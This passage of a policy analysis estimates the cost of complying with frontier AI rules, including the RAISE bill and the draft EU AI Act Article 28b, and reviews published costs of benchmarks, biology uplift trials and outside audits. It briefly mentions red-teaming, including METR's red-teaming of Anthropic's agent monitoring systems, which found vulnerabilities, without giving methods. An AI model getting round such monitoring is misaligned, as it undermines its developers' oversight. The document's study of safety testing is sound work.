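The US Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association all told the bureau that 5,000 hours was much too low, but Rinehart reports no alternative figure from them. The only dollar estimate he found came from Peko Wan, chief executive of Pundi X, which helps shops accept cryptocurrency. Wan told the trade publication PYMNTS that the rule could cost a company $570,000 to $815,500 a year. At $148 an hour, a market rate for cybersecurity consultants, the upper figure would pay for about 5,500 hours at one company, more than the bureau expected for the whole industry. A payments company is also an odd source for a frontier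 developer's costs.

A 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives good reason to doubt burden-hour estimates in general. As Rinehart recounts, 76 of the 200 estimates reviewed never converted the hours into dollars, and the Commerce estimate didn't either. One of the reviewed estimates was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours. The agencies' internal reviews had missed significant errors. Many estimates rested on the judgement of the officials running the programme, some of whom admitted they did not trust their own numbers.

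The estimates in the review erred in both directions, so it is better evidence that burden hours are unreliable than that they are biased. Rinehart uses it as background to his argument that official estimates are too low, but it gives no particular reason to think the Commerce figure is too low rather than too high.

The 5,000-hour estimate will never be tested in practice. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025. A year later, *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier 2026), a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI, described the rule as a proposal that "would have required" companies to report.

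### Three chatbots as compliance officers

To check the official figures, Rinehart asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as a compliance officer at a regulated company and estimate the hours needed in the first year and in each later year. They did this for the Commerce rule and for two sets of California privacy rules, which cover ordinary businesses and do not concern frontier models. One set requires companies to assess the risks of how they handle personal data. The other requires them to tell consumers when software makes significant decisions about them and to let them opt out.

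| Duty | Official hours | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy risk assessment, first year | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 |
| Privacy risk assessment, later years | 18–36 | 40–150 | 150–240 |
| Automated decisions, first year | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–730 |
| Commerce rule, first year | 333 | 280 | Claude 1,140; Grok 380 |

Rinehart concluded that the chatbots "consistently predicted much higher compliance costs" than the official sources. That is true of Claude, and of Grok on the privacy rules, but Grok's figure for the Commerce rule is only 14% above the official one. ChatGPT's first-year figures are lower than the official ones for the Commerce rule, mostly lower for automated decisions, and some higher and some lower for risk assessments. His conclusion is better supported for later years, when all three chatbots' estimates of the work were higher than the officials'. California's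 economists had assumed that the yearly cost would drop to between 15% and 30% of the first year's. Three months later, Rinehart wrote more cautiously that the chatbots had often come close to the official figures but with higher ongoing costs.

Rinehart's dollar totals for the privacy rules are too high. California's economists put the cost of the risk assessments at $207 million in the first year and $31 million to $62 million in each later year, or about $490 million to $770 million over ten years. Rinehart puts the ten-year cost at $4 billion to $7 billion, roughly nine times as much, even though he discounts future costs, which should have made his total smaller. His totals for the automated-decision rules and for the chatbots' hours are too high by about the same factor, so a single error probably affected all the calculations. It doesn't affect the hours in the table.

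### New York's bill in hours and dollars

In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, published in June 2025, Rinehart (2025) reports using a similar method on the RAISE bill, which covers frontier models. He had the leading chatbots read the bill and estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. Rinehart described the first-year estimate as one full-time employee. At 2,080 working hours a year, the range is equivalent to about half to one and a third full-time employees.

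Rinehart did not convert these hours into dollars, but his March article gives two suitable hourly rates. One is the $56.40 that California's economists used, which is the average of the wages for office staff ($25.91), compliance officers ($42.67) and lawyers ($100.61). The other is $148 for outside cybersecurity consultants, which he took from a website where contractors share what they charge.

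| Estimate for one company | Hours | At $56.40 an hour | At $148 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce rule, official figure | 333 | $18,800 | $49,300 |
| Commerce rule, Claude's figure | 1,140 | $64,300 | $168,700 |
| RAISE bill, first year | 1,070–2,810 | $60,300–$158,500 | $158,400–$415,900 |
| RAISE bill, each later year | 280–1,600 | $15,800–$90,200 | $41,400–$236,800 |

The estimated first-year cost of the RAISE bill depends as much on the wage as on the number of hours, since each changes the result by a factor of about 2.6. Frontier developers pay their engineers far more than $56.40 an hour, so the right-hand column is more realistic, though it may still be too low. Rinehart also quotes a contract rate of $395 an hour for software engineers, at which 2,810 hours would cost about $1.1 million.

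All of these are gross costs. The bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, argued that it would "not require many changes" from what most AI companies were already doing. If he was right, the additional cost would be close to zero. Rinehart accused supporters of such laws of playing down compliance costs, but his estimates of hours are consistent with Bores's claim because the chatbots estimated the total work, not the additional work.

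### Problems with the chatbot estimates

The chatbots' answers could not be checked against timesheets because no company had complied with the Commerce rule or the RAISE bill. Rinehart compared the answers with official estimates and took the gap as a sign that the officials were too optimistic. The gap could also mean that the chatbots' estimates were too pessimistic, perhaps because much of the writing about compliance comes from law firms and software vendors that sell help with it. Where a chatbot's answer came close to the official figure, that figure may have been in its training data.

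Rinehart got the idea from a 2024 paper by Park and colleagues, who used language models to simulate 1,052 real people. They based each simulation on an interview with the person and then measured how well the simulated answers matched the real ones, neither of which Rinehart did. An equivalent test of his method would compare a chatbot's estimates with the hours companies actually spend on a duty they already perform.

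The answers probably also depend on how the question is worded. A chatbot asked to act as a compliance officer will tend to list everything a careful one might do. If asked to act as a finance director at a company that already has a safety framework, it might well give a much lower number. Rinehart's articles report no repeated runs or alternative prompts, so the ranges don't show how much of the variation comes from the wording. Chatbots also differ widely on the same duty, and Claude's figure for the Commerce rule is four times ChatGPT's.

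Rinehart took the wide range for RAISE as a sign that the law would be unpredictable in practice. That may be partly right, because the bill was vague enough that a human expert might also have struggled to estimate its cost. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she wrote that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

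Hochul had already agreed with the legislature to rewrite the act, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The chatbots therefore read a version that developers don't have to follow. That version required regular outside audits, five years of detailed testing records and a judgement on whether each model was "unreasonably" risky to release. The amendments replaced the whole article with rules modelled on California's. The new text has no audits or release test, but it includes the disclosure statement, the quarterly summaries and the fee. Overall, it is probably less work for developers. If the fee were about $544,000, it would cost more than all the staff time in the highest RAISE estimate at $148 an hour.

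Rinehart called all of the March estimates "heroic" and offered the chatbots' answers only as a gut check. They are of some use as a rough guide to paperwork, and suggest that complying with a frontier-model law's paperwork requirements costs one developer between tens of thousands and several hundred thousand dollars a year. They are much weaker evidence on testing, because the RAISE totals do not show how many hours, if any, were for running evaluations, and staff hours leave out computing time and outside testers.

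### Compliance work that AI could do

Chatbots may prove more useful for doing compliance work than for estimating it. O'Keefe and Frazier argue that AI systems will soon perform many compliance tasks cheaply and with little supervision, so the cost of obeying a given rule should fall as AI improves. The two generally take opposite sides in the debate about regulating AI, which makes their argument more interesting than if it came from only one side.

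Some of the listed tasks are clerical. An AI system could follow changes in the law, turn them into internal procedures, file transparency reports, train staff and correspond with regulators. These tasks cover most of the paperwork SB 53 requires. Other tasks are technical, such as automated safety evaluations, much of cybersecurity and automated red-teaming, where one model looks for weaknesses in another. Some developers already use automated red-teaming.

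The paper does not measure any savings. It notes that compliance professionals report benefits from AI tools and that many companies sell them, but warns that vendors' claims deserve scepticism. It does cite a precedent, the Obama administration's Clean Power Plan. Complying with this climate rule for power stations became much cheaper than officially forecast, largely because the price of renewable energy kept dropping. If the same happens with compliance work, the hour estimates from 2024 and 2025 will soon be too high, even if they were accurate when made.

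O'Keefe and Frazier would build this into the law with an "automatability trigger," under which a legislature passes a safety rule that takes effect only once there is a cheap automated way to comply. Their example is a rule against exporting the weights of models that make it much easier to engineer a pathogen. It would take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce found that an automated test could identify such models with error rates of no more than 1%, at no more than $10,000 per model. All of these numbers are placeholders. A trigger would limit how much companies pay to comply, whereas thresholds based on compute or revenue, like those in SB 53, limit only which companies pay.

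The harmful capability could arrive before the cheap test does, so the rule would not be in force when it is needed. The paper acknowledges this risk and adds that a cheap, accurate test for dangerous biological abilities could help someone train a model to have them. The trigger would also be hard to define, because officials would need to predict how much a tool would save each company.

O'Keefe and Frazier expect some compliance costs to remain, and larger ones than the law professor Paul Ohm expects. Ohm has argued that AI will bring the cost of complying with most regulations close to zero. An AI system that works through a computer cannot guard a data centre, so physical security for model weights stays expensive. Some red-teaming depends on people trying to misuse a model in ways that nobody has thought of. Current tests of whether a model helps a novice make a biological weapon also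 rely heavily on human experts, whom a large company can afford more easily than a small one. And no tool can shorten a waiting period set by law. O'Keefe and Frazier give the example of a six-month "adaptation buffer" before a developer may release the weights of its most advanced models.

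## A per-model calculation for general-purpose AI

In December 2023, EU negotiators had not yet agreed on rules for general-purpose models. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated what it would cost for a single model to comply with Article 28b of the European Parliament's draft, the strictest text under discussion. Article 28b was not included in the final law. The Future Society was arguing for strict rules and called the cost "negligible", so its assumptions need checking. It published nearly all of them, which makes the estimate easy to recalculate.

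| Training compute | Internal evaluation | External evaluation | Documents and quality management | Total | Investment in the model | Compliance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | €363,000 | €101,000 | €360,000 | €824,000 | €61 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 FLOP | €483,000 | €138,000 | €360,000 | €981,000 | €234 million | 0.42% |
| GPT-4 (about 2.1 × 10^25) | €508,000 | €161,000 | €360,000 | €1.03 million | €457 million | 0.22% |
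| 10^26 FLOP | €644,000 | €410,000 | €360,000 | €1.41 million | €1,993 million | 0.07% |

No model had reached 10^26 FLOP at the time, so the last row was a projection. From the first row to the last, investment grows 33-fold, but the compliance cost is assumed to grow only 1.7-fold. That assumption accounts for almost all of the fall in compliance cost as a percentage of investment. If the compliance cost had grown in proportion to investment, it would have been about €27 million for the largest model, not €1.4 million.

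### Rebuilding the 10^26 case

For internal evaluation, The Future Society assumed that a developer would need five extra people. Three are operations and legal staff on €200,000 a year. The other two are professional red-teamers or research scientists on €424,906, the highest salary it found in a job advert from the AI developer Anthropic. A 10^24 model keeps them busy for three months, and each tenfold increase in compute adds a third to the time, which gives 5.33 months at 10^26:

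(3 × €200,000 + 2 × €424,906) × 5.33 ÷ 12 ≈ €644,000

In an external evaluation, an outside body checks that the model complies. At 10^26, one round takes three months. The outside experts work ten days a month at $3,000 a day, which comes to about €83,000 at €0.92 to the dollar, the rate that reproduces the published total. The developer assigns one and a half of its own staff to help them, at a cost of about €103,000, and pays a flat fee of €30,000 for the evaluator's other costs. One round costs about €216,000 in total.

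The Future Society expected 90% of models at this scale to fail the first round and all of those to pass the second. A model would therefore go through 1.9 rounds on average, and the average cost would be €410,000.

Documentation and quality management cost €360,000 at every size, with about €30,000 for technical documentation and €330,000 for a quality-management system. The €330,000 figure comes from the 100-person medical-device firm in the 2021 study of high-risk systems.

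The three parts add up to €1.41 million. The Future Society divided this by the investment plus the compliance cost, which gives almost the same result as dividing by the investment alone.

### Testing the cost side

The calculation counts only work that Article 28b would add. The five internal staff are in addition to the red-teaming that, according to The Future Society, every affected company already did. This is a fair way to estimate the added cost for an established developer. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) note in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that many frontier developers already build outside evaluations into their releases, so a formal review of a model adds less cost and disruption than it otherwise would. A newcomer would also have to pay for the existing red-teaming, which the calculation does not price.

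For the same reason, The Future Society left whole duties out of its cost estimate. Article 28b required developers to reduce foreseeable risks, check their training data for bias and achieve appropriate cybersecurity, and the estimate covered none of this work. The Future Society pointed out that developers already fine-tuned their models to filter harmful speech, whether to obey other laws or to please users. This argument is good for speech filters but weaker for cybersecurity, where a regulator might well ask for more than a company would choose to buy. The Future Society called its result an "upper bound" because the draft was so demanding, but it can only be an upper bound for the tasks it priced.

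It also left out the cost of computing for the tests. If testing used 1% as much computing as a $100 million training run, it would add about €920,000 and raise the total by 65%. The right percentage is unknown. Even for much simpler audits, researchers are only starting to measure how much computing an auditor needs. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied the networks' size, their access to the audited model's inner workings, and the number of queries they could make.

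Queries and computing mattered more than access for measuring whether a model treats two groups differently, but access mattered more for catching a developer that reported a false answer. One resource could sometimes replace another, so a developer that refuses to give access to its model might have to pay for more testing instead. However, the auditing networks had at most 200,000 parameters, so the results are weak evidence of what it would cost to test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities.

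The assumption about failed evaluations looks doubtful. The Future Society defended it by saying that a model that failed twice would indicate a severely problematic provider, whose costs would not be representative. If every round instead had the same 90% failure rate, a model would need ten rounds on average. External evaluation would then cost €2.2 million and the total would rise to €3.2 million, which is still only 0.16% of the investment, but at three months per round the evaluations would take two and a half years.

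Even 1.9 rounds take nearly six months, and Article 28b required compliance before release. The calculation leaves out the cost of this delay. If the developer had borrowed the whole €1.99 billion at 5% a year, the interest over that time would be about €47 million, 33 times the estimated cost of compliance. The real loss should be much smaller, because a developer would use its chips for other work during the delay. But if the chips are also used for other work, their full cost should not be counted in this model's budget.

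The calculation also omits the cost of fixing what the evaluators find, even though nine in ten models are assumed to fail before they pass. The fix might be a cheap output filter or months of retraining.

The calculation also includes little outside expertise. Thirty expert-days over three months is less than half of one person's time, for what The Future Society called a "stringent" evaluation of a poorly understood model. Five full-time experts would bring the total to about €3 million. The €30,000 flat fee draws on the cost of safety approvals in other industries, which ranged from €4,500 for low-voltage equipment to €55,000 for construction products. Frontier AI evaluation had no mature market in 2023 to take a price from.

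The estimate is too high for some companies because The Future Society counted the full cost of a quality-management system for each model, although one system serves a whole company. A developer that released four models under one system would pay €82,500 per model, not €330,000. However, a system designed for 100 people would probably be too small for a leading AI developer.

Most of these corrections are small. Doubling the salaries of the developer's own staff, hiring five full-time outside experts and paying for the computing in the example above would together raise the cost at 10^26 to about €4.7 million, or 0.24% of the investment. The cost would reach €14 million or €141 million only if the developer also had large expenses that the calculation leaves out, such as those from new safeguards, better security, repairs and delay.

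### What counts as the investment

Hardware makes up more than 97% of the €1.99 billion. The Future Society started from GPT-4, which it estimated needed 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips at about $12,500 each, or €289 million in total. It added €124 million for networking and other hardware, €41 million for a year of staff costs and €2 million for energy. For other models, it scaled every cost except staff in proportion to training compute.

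The calculation thus counts the full price of the cluster as a cost of one model, although the chips can later train other models and serve customers. The Future Society gave two reasons. First, cloud companies often had no cluster large enough to rent out for such a training run, so developers had to buy chips, and raising the money was the real obstacle to building a model. Second, it treated compliance as an investment that improves the product and the company's reputation, so it ignored any value that both the chips and the compliance work kept afterwards.

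Capital is a sensible measure of who can enter the market but not of what one model costs, because chips keep far more of their value for the next model than a compliance file does. If four models shared the cluster equally, the investment in a 10^26 model would fall to about €536 million and the compliance share would rise to 0.26%.

Estimates that cover only the training run are much lower. O'Keefe and Frazier put the training cost of a 10^26 model at roughly $100 million in 2023, about a twentieth of The Future Society's figure. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites an estimate of $41 million for GPT-4 from the research group Epoch AI, about a twelfth of The Future Society's corresponding figure. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives a cost of "tens of millions of Euros" for a model at the 10^25 threshold.

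The final training run alone is too narrow a measure of a model's cost because it leaves out the failed experiments and earlier models that made the final model possible. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that regulators should count all the technical costs and compute that go into a system, partly because a narrow definition is easy to game. A fair budget for one model probably lies between the price of the final run and the price of the whole cluster.

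The assumed staff cost affects the compliance share more for smaller models. The Future Society assumed that every developer spends €41 million on staff, half of OpenAI's reported staff spending in 2022. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, that is two-thirds of the total investment. A start-up that spent €5 million on staff would have invested about €24 million in such a model, and compliance would be 3.4% of that investment instead of 1.34%.

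### Multiplying the cost by 10 and by 100

The table below shows larger compliance costs as a percentage of each kind of budget. Each percentage is the cost divided by the budget alone, so the first figure for GPT-4 is 0.23% rather than the published 0.22%.

| Compliance cost | 10^26 model, whole cluster (€1,993 million) | 10^26 model, training run only (€92 million) | GPT-4, whole cluster (€457 million) | GPT-4, training run only (€38 million) |
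|---|---|---|---|---|
| As calculated | 0.07% | 1.5% | 0.23% | 2.7% |
| 10 times higher | 0.7% | 15% | 2.3% | 27% |
| 100 times higher | 7% | 154% | 23% | 273% |

If the developer has to buy the whole cluster, the conclusion holds up well at 10^26. The cost would have to be 14 times higher to reach 1% of the investment and 141 times higher to reach 10%. For GPT-4, a cost about 4 times higher would reach 1%.

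The compliance cost is already above 1% of the cost of the training run alone, and multiplying it by ten makes it a serious expense. Multiplied by 100, it exceeds the cost of the training. These two columns overstate the burden somewhat, because the compliance cost is mostly wages and the budget doesn't include any wages.

The cost of the extra testing and paperwork can therefore fairly be called "negligible" for a company that can afford its own cluster. The law as a whole may still be expensive, and the tests alone may be expensive for a company that rents its chips.

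### From Article 28b to the adopted law

Article 28b of the draft AI Act applied to every foundation model, including open-source ones, whatever its training compute. The final Act requires evaluation and risk reduction only for models with systemic risk, normally those trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

A 10^24 FLOP model, which has the highest percentage cost in the calculation, will therefore usually be subject only to the Article 53 duties, which require technical documentation but no quality-management system. The Future Society prices the documentation at up to €30,000, or about 0.05% of the investment. The copyright policy and the public summary of training content would add to that cost.

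For larger models the calculation misses a good deal:

| Duty | Draft Article 28b | Adopted Articles 53 and 55, and the Code of Practice | In the calculation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Yes, involving independent experts | Yes, for systemic-risk models | Staff, experts and fees, but no computing |
| Technical documentation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Quality-management system | Yes | Not by that name; the Code requires a safety framework and assigned responsibilities | Yes |
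| Safeguards | Yes | Yes, for systemic-risk models | No |
| Cybersecurity | Yes | Yes, including physical infrastructure | No |
| Copyright | Summary of protected training data, for generative models | Policy and public summary of training content | No |
| Serious incidents | No | Tracking and reporting | No |
| Monitoring after release | Not spelled out | Yes, under the Code | No |

The calculation also includes the provider's notice to the Commission, due within two weeks of a model meeting the systemic-risk threshold. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) explains that the provider can use this notice to argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The notice itself should take little time, but the argument could take considerable legal and technical work.

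Under the Code, the company itself decides whether the risks are acceptable, without The Future Society's pass-or-fail check by an outside body. The safety and security chapter, in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, sets no limit on how many times the company may have to repeat the assessment. The cost of a bad result is therefore open-ended, whereas The Future Society capped it at one more evaluation.

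Assessment also continues after release. A company must update the model report for each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model's abilities and behaviour have not changed, a more capable model will replace it within a month, or it counts as similarly safe to an earlier model. If a 10^26 model needs updates after six and twelve months, and each update requires repeating all the evaluations at The Future Society's prices, the total rises from €1.41 million to about €3.5 million. The actual cost should be lower, because the Code lets companies reuse earlier assessments that are still valid and cover several closely linked models in one report.

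Incident reporting will cost little in a year without a serious incident and far more after one. After its first report, the company sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then a final report within 60 days of the resolution. The final report must include a root cause analysis, which could occupy the same specialists who run the evaluations.

The Code also expects companies to assign someone to check that their risk management works, such as a head of internal audit with a supporting team. Gomez and colleagues compare ways of setting up such a team. They rate audits of the models themselves as high-cost, because these need scarce specialists, dedicated infrastructure and repeated testing. They rate audits of decision-making and oversight as low-cost, but give no amounts for either. At The Future Society's salary figure of €200,000 each, a team of three would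 cost €600,000 a year for the whole company, not for each model.

### Estimates since 2023

Nobody appears to have published a comparable calculation for the adopted Articles 53 and 55. Later work mostly reuses older figures or describes costs without putting a figure on them. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), for example, says compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some "AI systems and models" and increase development costs by up to 17%. Both numbers match the 2021 estimates for high-risk systems. For The Future Society's 10^26 model, a 17% increase would be €339 million, about 240 times The Future Society's own estimate of the compliance cost.

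*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) discusses what it would cost a developer to have outsiders check whether it follows its own safety framework. The company would pay the reviewer's fees, and its managers, lawyers and interviewed employees would spend time on the review. Some of these costs stay the same however narrow the review is, so they are a greater burden for small companies. A short internal review beforehand and a single contact person can reduce the costs. The Future Society tries to price the same kind of help with its figure of one and a half support staff.

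The closest later estimate is in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes four levels of outside audit and attaches a rough price to them. The prices are for a whole engagement, which may examine the company as well as its models. They are loose estimates based on how long and how deep an audit is, with "very high uncertainty", and not a sum of hours and wages. Replacing The Future Society's external evaluation with each of them, at the same exchange rate, gives these totals for a 10^26 model:

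| Audit level | What the auditors do | Estimated price | Total compliance cost | Share of €1,993 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Test the model from outside for weeks or a few months, and largely trust the company's statements | $300,000–600,000 | €1.3–1.6 million | 0.06–0.08% |
| 2 | Spend months repeating some of the company's tests and checking its records | $1 million or more | €1.9 million or more | 0.10% or more |
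| 3 and 4 | Monitor the company continuously, with full access | Several million dollars a year | €5.6 million, if the audit costs $5 million | 0.28% |

The first level costs about as much as The Future Society's estimate of $446,000 for an external evaluation. The two estimates use different methods, so their agreement is mildly reassuring, but both are guesses about a market that barely exists. The paper recommends the first level as a minimum for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced systems. It considers the third very difficult at present and the fourth infeasible.

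Neither the AI Act nor the Code requires audits of the third or fourth kind, so those prices indicate what a stricter law might cost. Even at $5 million a year, the audit would be a small expense for a company that had spent €2 billion on a cluster. *Frontier AI Auditing* predicts that automation will lower the prices, but that auditors may need more computing power as the stakes rise, which could cancel out the saving.

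## What capability tests and outside reviews cost in practice

Most of the estimates so far start from assumed hours and wages, but a few organisations have published what they spent on testing or examining AI models. The amounts range from tens of dollars for one pass through a benchmark to $1.9 million for a laboratory trial with human volunteers. These organisations did much the same work that Article 55 requires and that a developer might promise in its SB 53 framework, though they were not developers obeying a law.

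### Automated benchmark runs

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with automatic marking. Newer benchmarks test agents, models that work through a task in many steps and use tools such as a web browser. Software called a scaffold passes the model's commands to the tools and returns the results. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on nine agent benchmarks. The 21,730 attempts at tasks cost about $40,000 in computing, or $1.84 per attempt.

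The benchmarks cover programming, web browsing, scientific work and customer service, and none of them measures a dangerous capability. But a test of whether an agent can break into a computer network uses the same kind of loop, so the leaderboard is a fair guide to the price of running one. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, compiled the cost of a full run on seven of the benchmarks:

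| Benchmark | What the agent does | Tasks | Median run | Costliest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline | Handles airline customers' requests | 50 | $22 | $180 |
| USACO | Solves programming-contest problems | 307 | $56 | $276 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproduces the results of research papers | 45 | $66 | $510 |
| SciCode | Programs scientific algorithms | 65 | $67 | $625 |
| GAIA | Answers questions that need web research | 165 | $140 | $2,829 |
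| SWE-bench Verified (short version) | Fixes faults in real software | 50 | $163 | $1,600 |
| Online Mind2Web | Carries out tasks on websites | 300 | $276 | $1,610 |
| All seven | | 982 | $790 | $7,630 |

Much of the spread in testing costs comes from the models' prices. In September 2025, a million tokens of input (a token is a word or part of one) cost $15 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 10 cents for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On SWE-bench, the cost per task ranged from 8 cents to $32.

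Cost also rises faster than the number of steps in a task, because at each step the model usually has to read everything that has happened so far. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, the model reads 55,000 tokens over a 10-step task and 5.05 million over a 100-step task, about 92 times as many. At the Opus price, reading those tokens costs $0.83 for the short task and $76 for the long one. Providers often discount text the model has just processed, which reduces the gap. Ndzomga's figure of $2,829 for the most expensive GAIA run is the price before any such discount.

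These are prices for outside customers. A developer testing its own model pays only for chips and electricity, so its cost should be lower. But Kapoor and colleagues ran each combination of model and scaffold only once, and a careful developer would repeat the tests because agents' performance varies between runs. Five repeats of the most expensive run on all seven benchmarks would cost about $38,000, less than a tenth of the salary The Future Society assumed for one red-teamer.

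Staff can easily cost more than computing. Before the leaderboard's shared software existed, setting up a single benchmark could take one person a week. At the same red-teamer's salary, a week costs about $8,900, more than the most expensive agent's runs on all seven benchmarks combined. The $40,000 excludes this labour and the engineering that let the team run tests on hundreds of virtual machines at once.

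Kapoor and colleagues also paid for runs they couldn't use. They had to discard one scaffold's results on the airline benchmark after discovering that test answers had leaked into the scaffold. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) identifies three errors in the leaderboard, which its maintainers have since reproduced and disclosed. The paper also warns that if a program counts a model call twice, the cost still looks plausible. The figures in the table are therefore good enough for orders of magnitude, but not for comparing models' costs closely.

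Ndzomga proposes saving money by running only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved. This cuts the number of tasks by 44% to 70% and still ranks agents in nearly the right order, but it predicts an agent's actual score much less well. In the best case, scores on the shortened tests explained 90% of the variation in full scores, but this fell to 54% when Ndzomga split the agents at random into one group for choosing tasks and another for testing the prediction. The ranking is enough for a leaderboard, but a developer whose safety framework sets a risk threshold needs to know whether a model has crossed it, and so can't safely count on this saving.

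Writing a benchmark costs far more than running it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million to create and LAB-Bench, a broader biology benchmark, $2.9 million. Any number of developers can then use the same test, but it may not stay useful for long. A biology benchmark can help rule out danger while models score below human experts, and METR notes that models now overtake the experts on most benchmarks within months. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialities. Once models outscore the experts, a developer who wants reassurance needs a harder benchmark or a different kind of test.

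### Expert red-teaming

Few figures on red-teaming have been published, and the most useful one is for the time it takes. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its own AI agents. The tester found several new vulnerabilities.

METR gives no price, but the rates from earlier estimates allow a rough one. Three weeks is 15 working days, or about 120 hours:

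| Rate | Source of the rate | Estimated cost of three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| $148 an hour | Cybersecurity consultants, from Rinehart | $17,800 |
| $3,000 a day | Outside experts, from The Future Society | $45,000 |
| $395 an hour | Contract software engineers, from Rinehart | $47,400 |

The estimate leaves out computing and the time of the Anthropic staff who arranged access. Even so, 120 hours is four times what Renda and colleagues allowed for red-teaming a high-risk system in 2021, and those hours covered only part of one company's defences.

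Red-teaming a model for dangerous knowledge requires specialists in each field. Suppose a developer hires five experts for three weeks in each of four areas, such as biology, chemistry, cyberattacks and loss of control. At $3,000 per expert per day, that comes to $900,000. The number of experts is a guess, since Article 55 doesn't specify one.

### Trials with human volunteers

A model can do well on a biology exam and still be little help to a beginner in a laboratory. To measure that help directly, researchers run a randomised controlled trial, in which they randomly assign participants to work with or without the model. The difference in success between the two groups is the model's "uplift".

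*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory. The research organisation Active Site ran the trial from June to August 2025 with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Of these, 77 had access to models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, they attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They got safety training but no protocols or help.

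Four people in the model group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The model group did somewhat better on most individual tasks and got further through the steps. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that a model multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR, which worked on it with Active Site. It also took four people more than a year. METR gives only the total, so the split below is an estimate, with assumed pay of $20 an hour for participants and $200,000 a year for staff:

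| Part of the cost | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 people × 156 hours × $20 | $477,000 |
| Core team | 4 people × 1 year × $200,000 | $800,000 |
| Laboratory, materials, computing and everything else | What remains of $1.9 million | $623,000 |

The participants' share is probably a little too high, because 25 of the 153 dropped out or missed too many sessions. The staff share could be too low, because the team worked for over a year, or too high, if some of their pay came from another budget.

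The $1.9 million trial could detect a large effect but not a small one. METR gives 15 percentage points as an example of uplift that a future trial might find. By the usual formula for sample sizes, a trial needs about 65 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size from 6.6%, so this one was big enough. For the same chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%, it would need about 340 per group. The extra 527 participants would add $1.6 million in pay alone at $20 an hour, and the laboratory would need room for them. A developer whose framework treats a doubling of novices' success as dangerous would have to pay well over $1.9 million to rule out such an increase.

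Studies with experts would cost even more. METR considers them essential for some threats, such as models that help a skilled team design a new weapon, but much harder to run. If the 153 participants had been specialists earning $148 an hour, their pay would have been about $3.5 million. A real study would probably use fewer specialists, in small teams, which would make it harder to separate the model's effect from chance.

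Time is a bigger obstacle than money, at least for a company with a release date. METR writes that developers typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and launching it, and that four new frontier models came out during the eight-week trial. It proposes running trials perhaps twice a year, each covering several models, and using the results to check the faster benchmarks. At the same price, two trials would cost $3.8 million a year, or $760,000 each for five developers splitting the cost. Sharing makes sense because METR says that most of the costs are fixed and adding another model is straightforward, though finding a team that can organise the trial is harder than paying for it.

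Twice-yearly trials work only if a company can still tighten a model's safeguards after release. It can't do that once it has published the weights, so a developer of open-weight models would need the results before release and would bear the cost of waiting for them.

### The price of an outside investigation

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined an incident at OpenAI and used roughly $400,000 in API credits, which pay for access to a company's models. OpenAI supplied the credits free, and METR took no payment. Three people, two from METR and one from Redwood Research on contract to METR, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices.

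At $3,000 a day, 18 person-days on site would cost $54,000. The team must also have worked off site, since four weeks passed between the first visit and publication. If all three had worked full time for those four weeks, their labour would have cost $180,000, less than half the $400,000 value of the credits. The Future Society's €410,000 for an external evaluation does not include computing, which was probably the largest item in this investigation. The $400,000 is presumably a retail value, though, so the credits would have cost OpenAI less.

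Developers also contribute to outside tests in ways that have no published price. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI provided two versions of the model, access to its unedited reasoning, a setup guide for outside assessors and answers to a questionnaire. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff then had to review and approve METR's post. The staff time spent on this work would count toward a developer's gross cost but would not appear in METR's accounts.

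### What evaluators' budgets show

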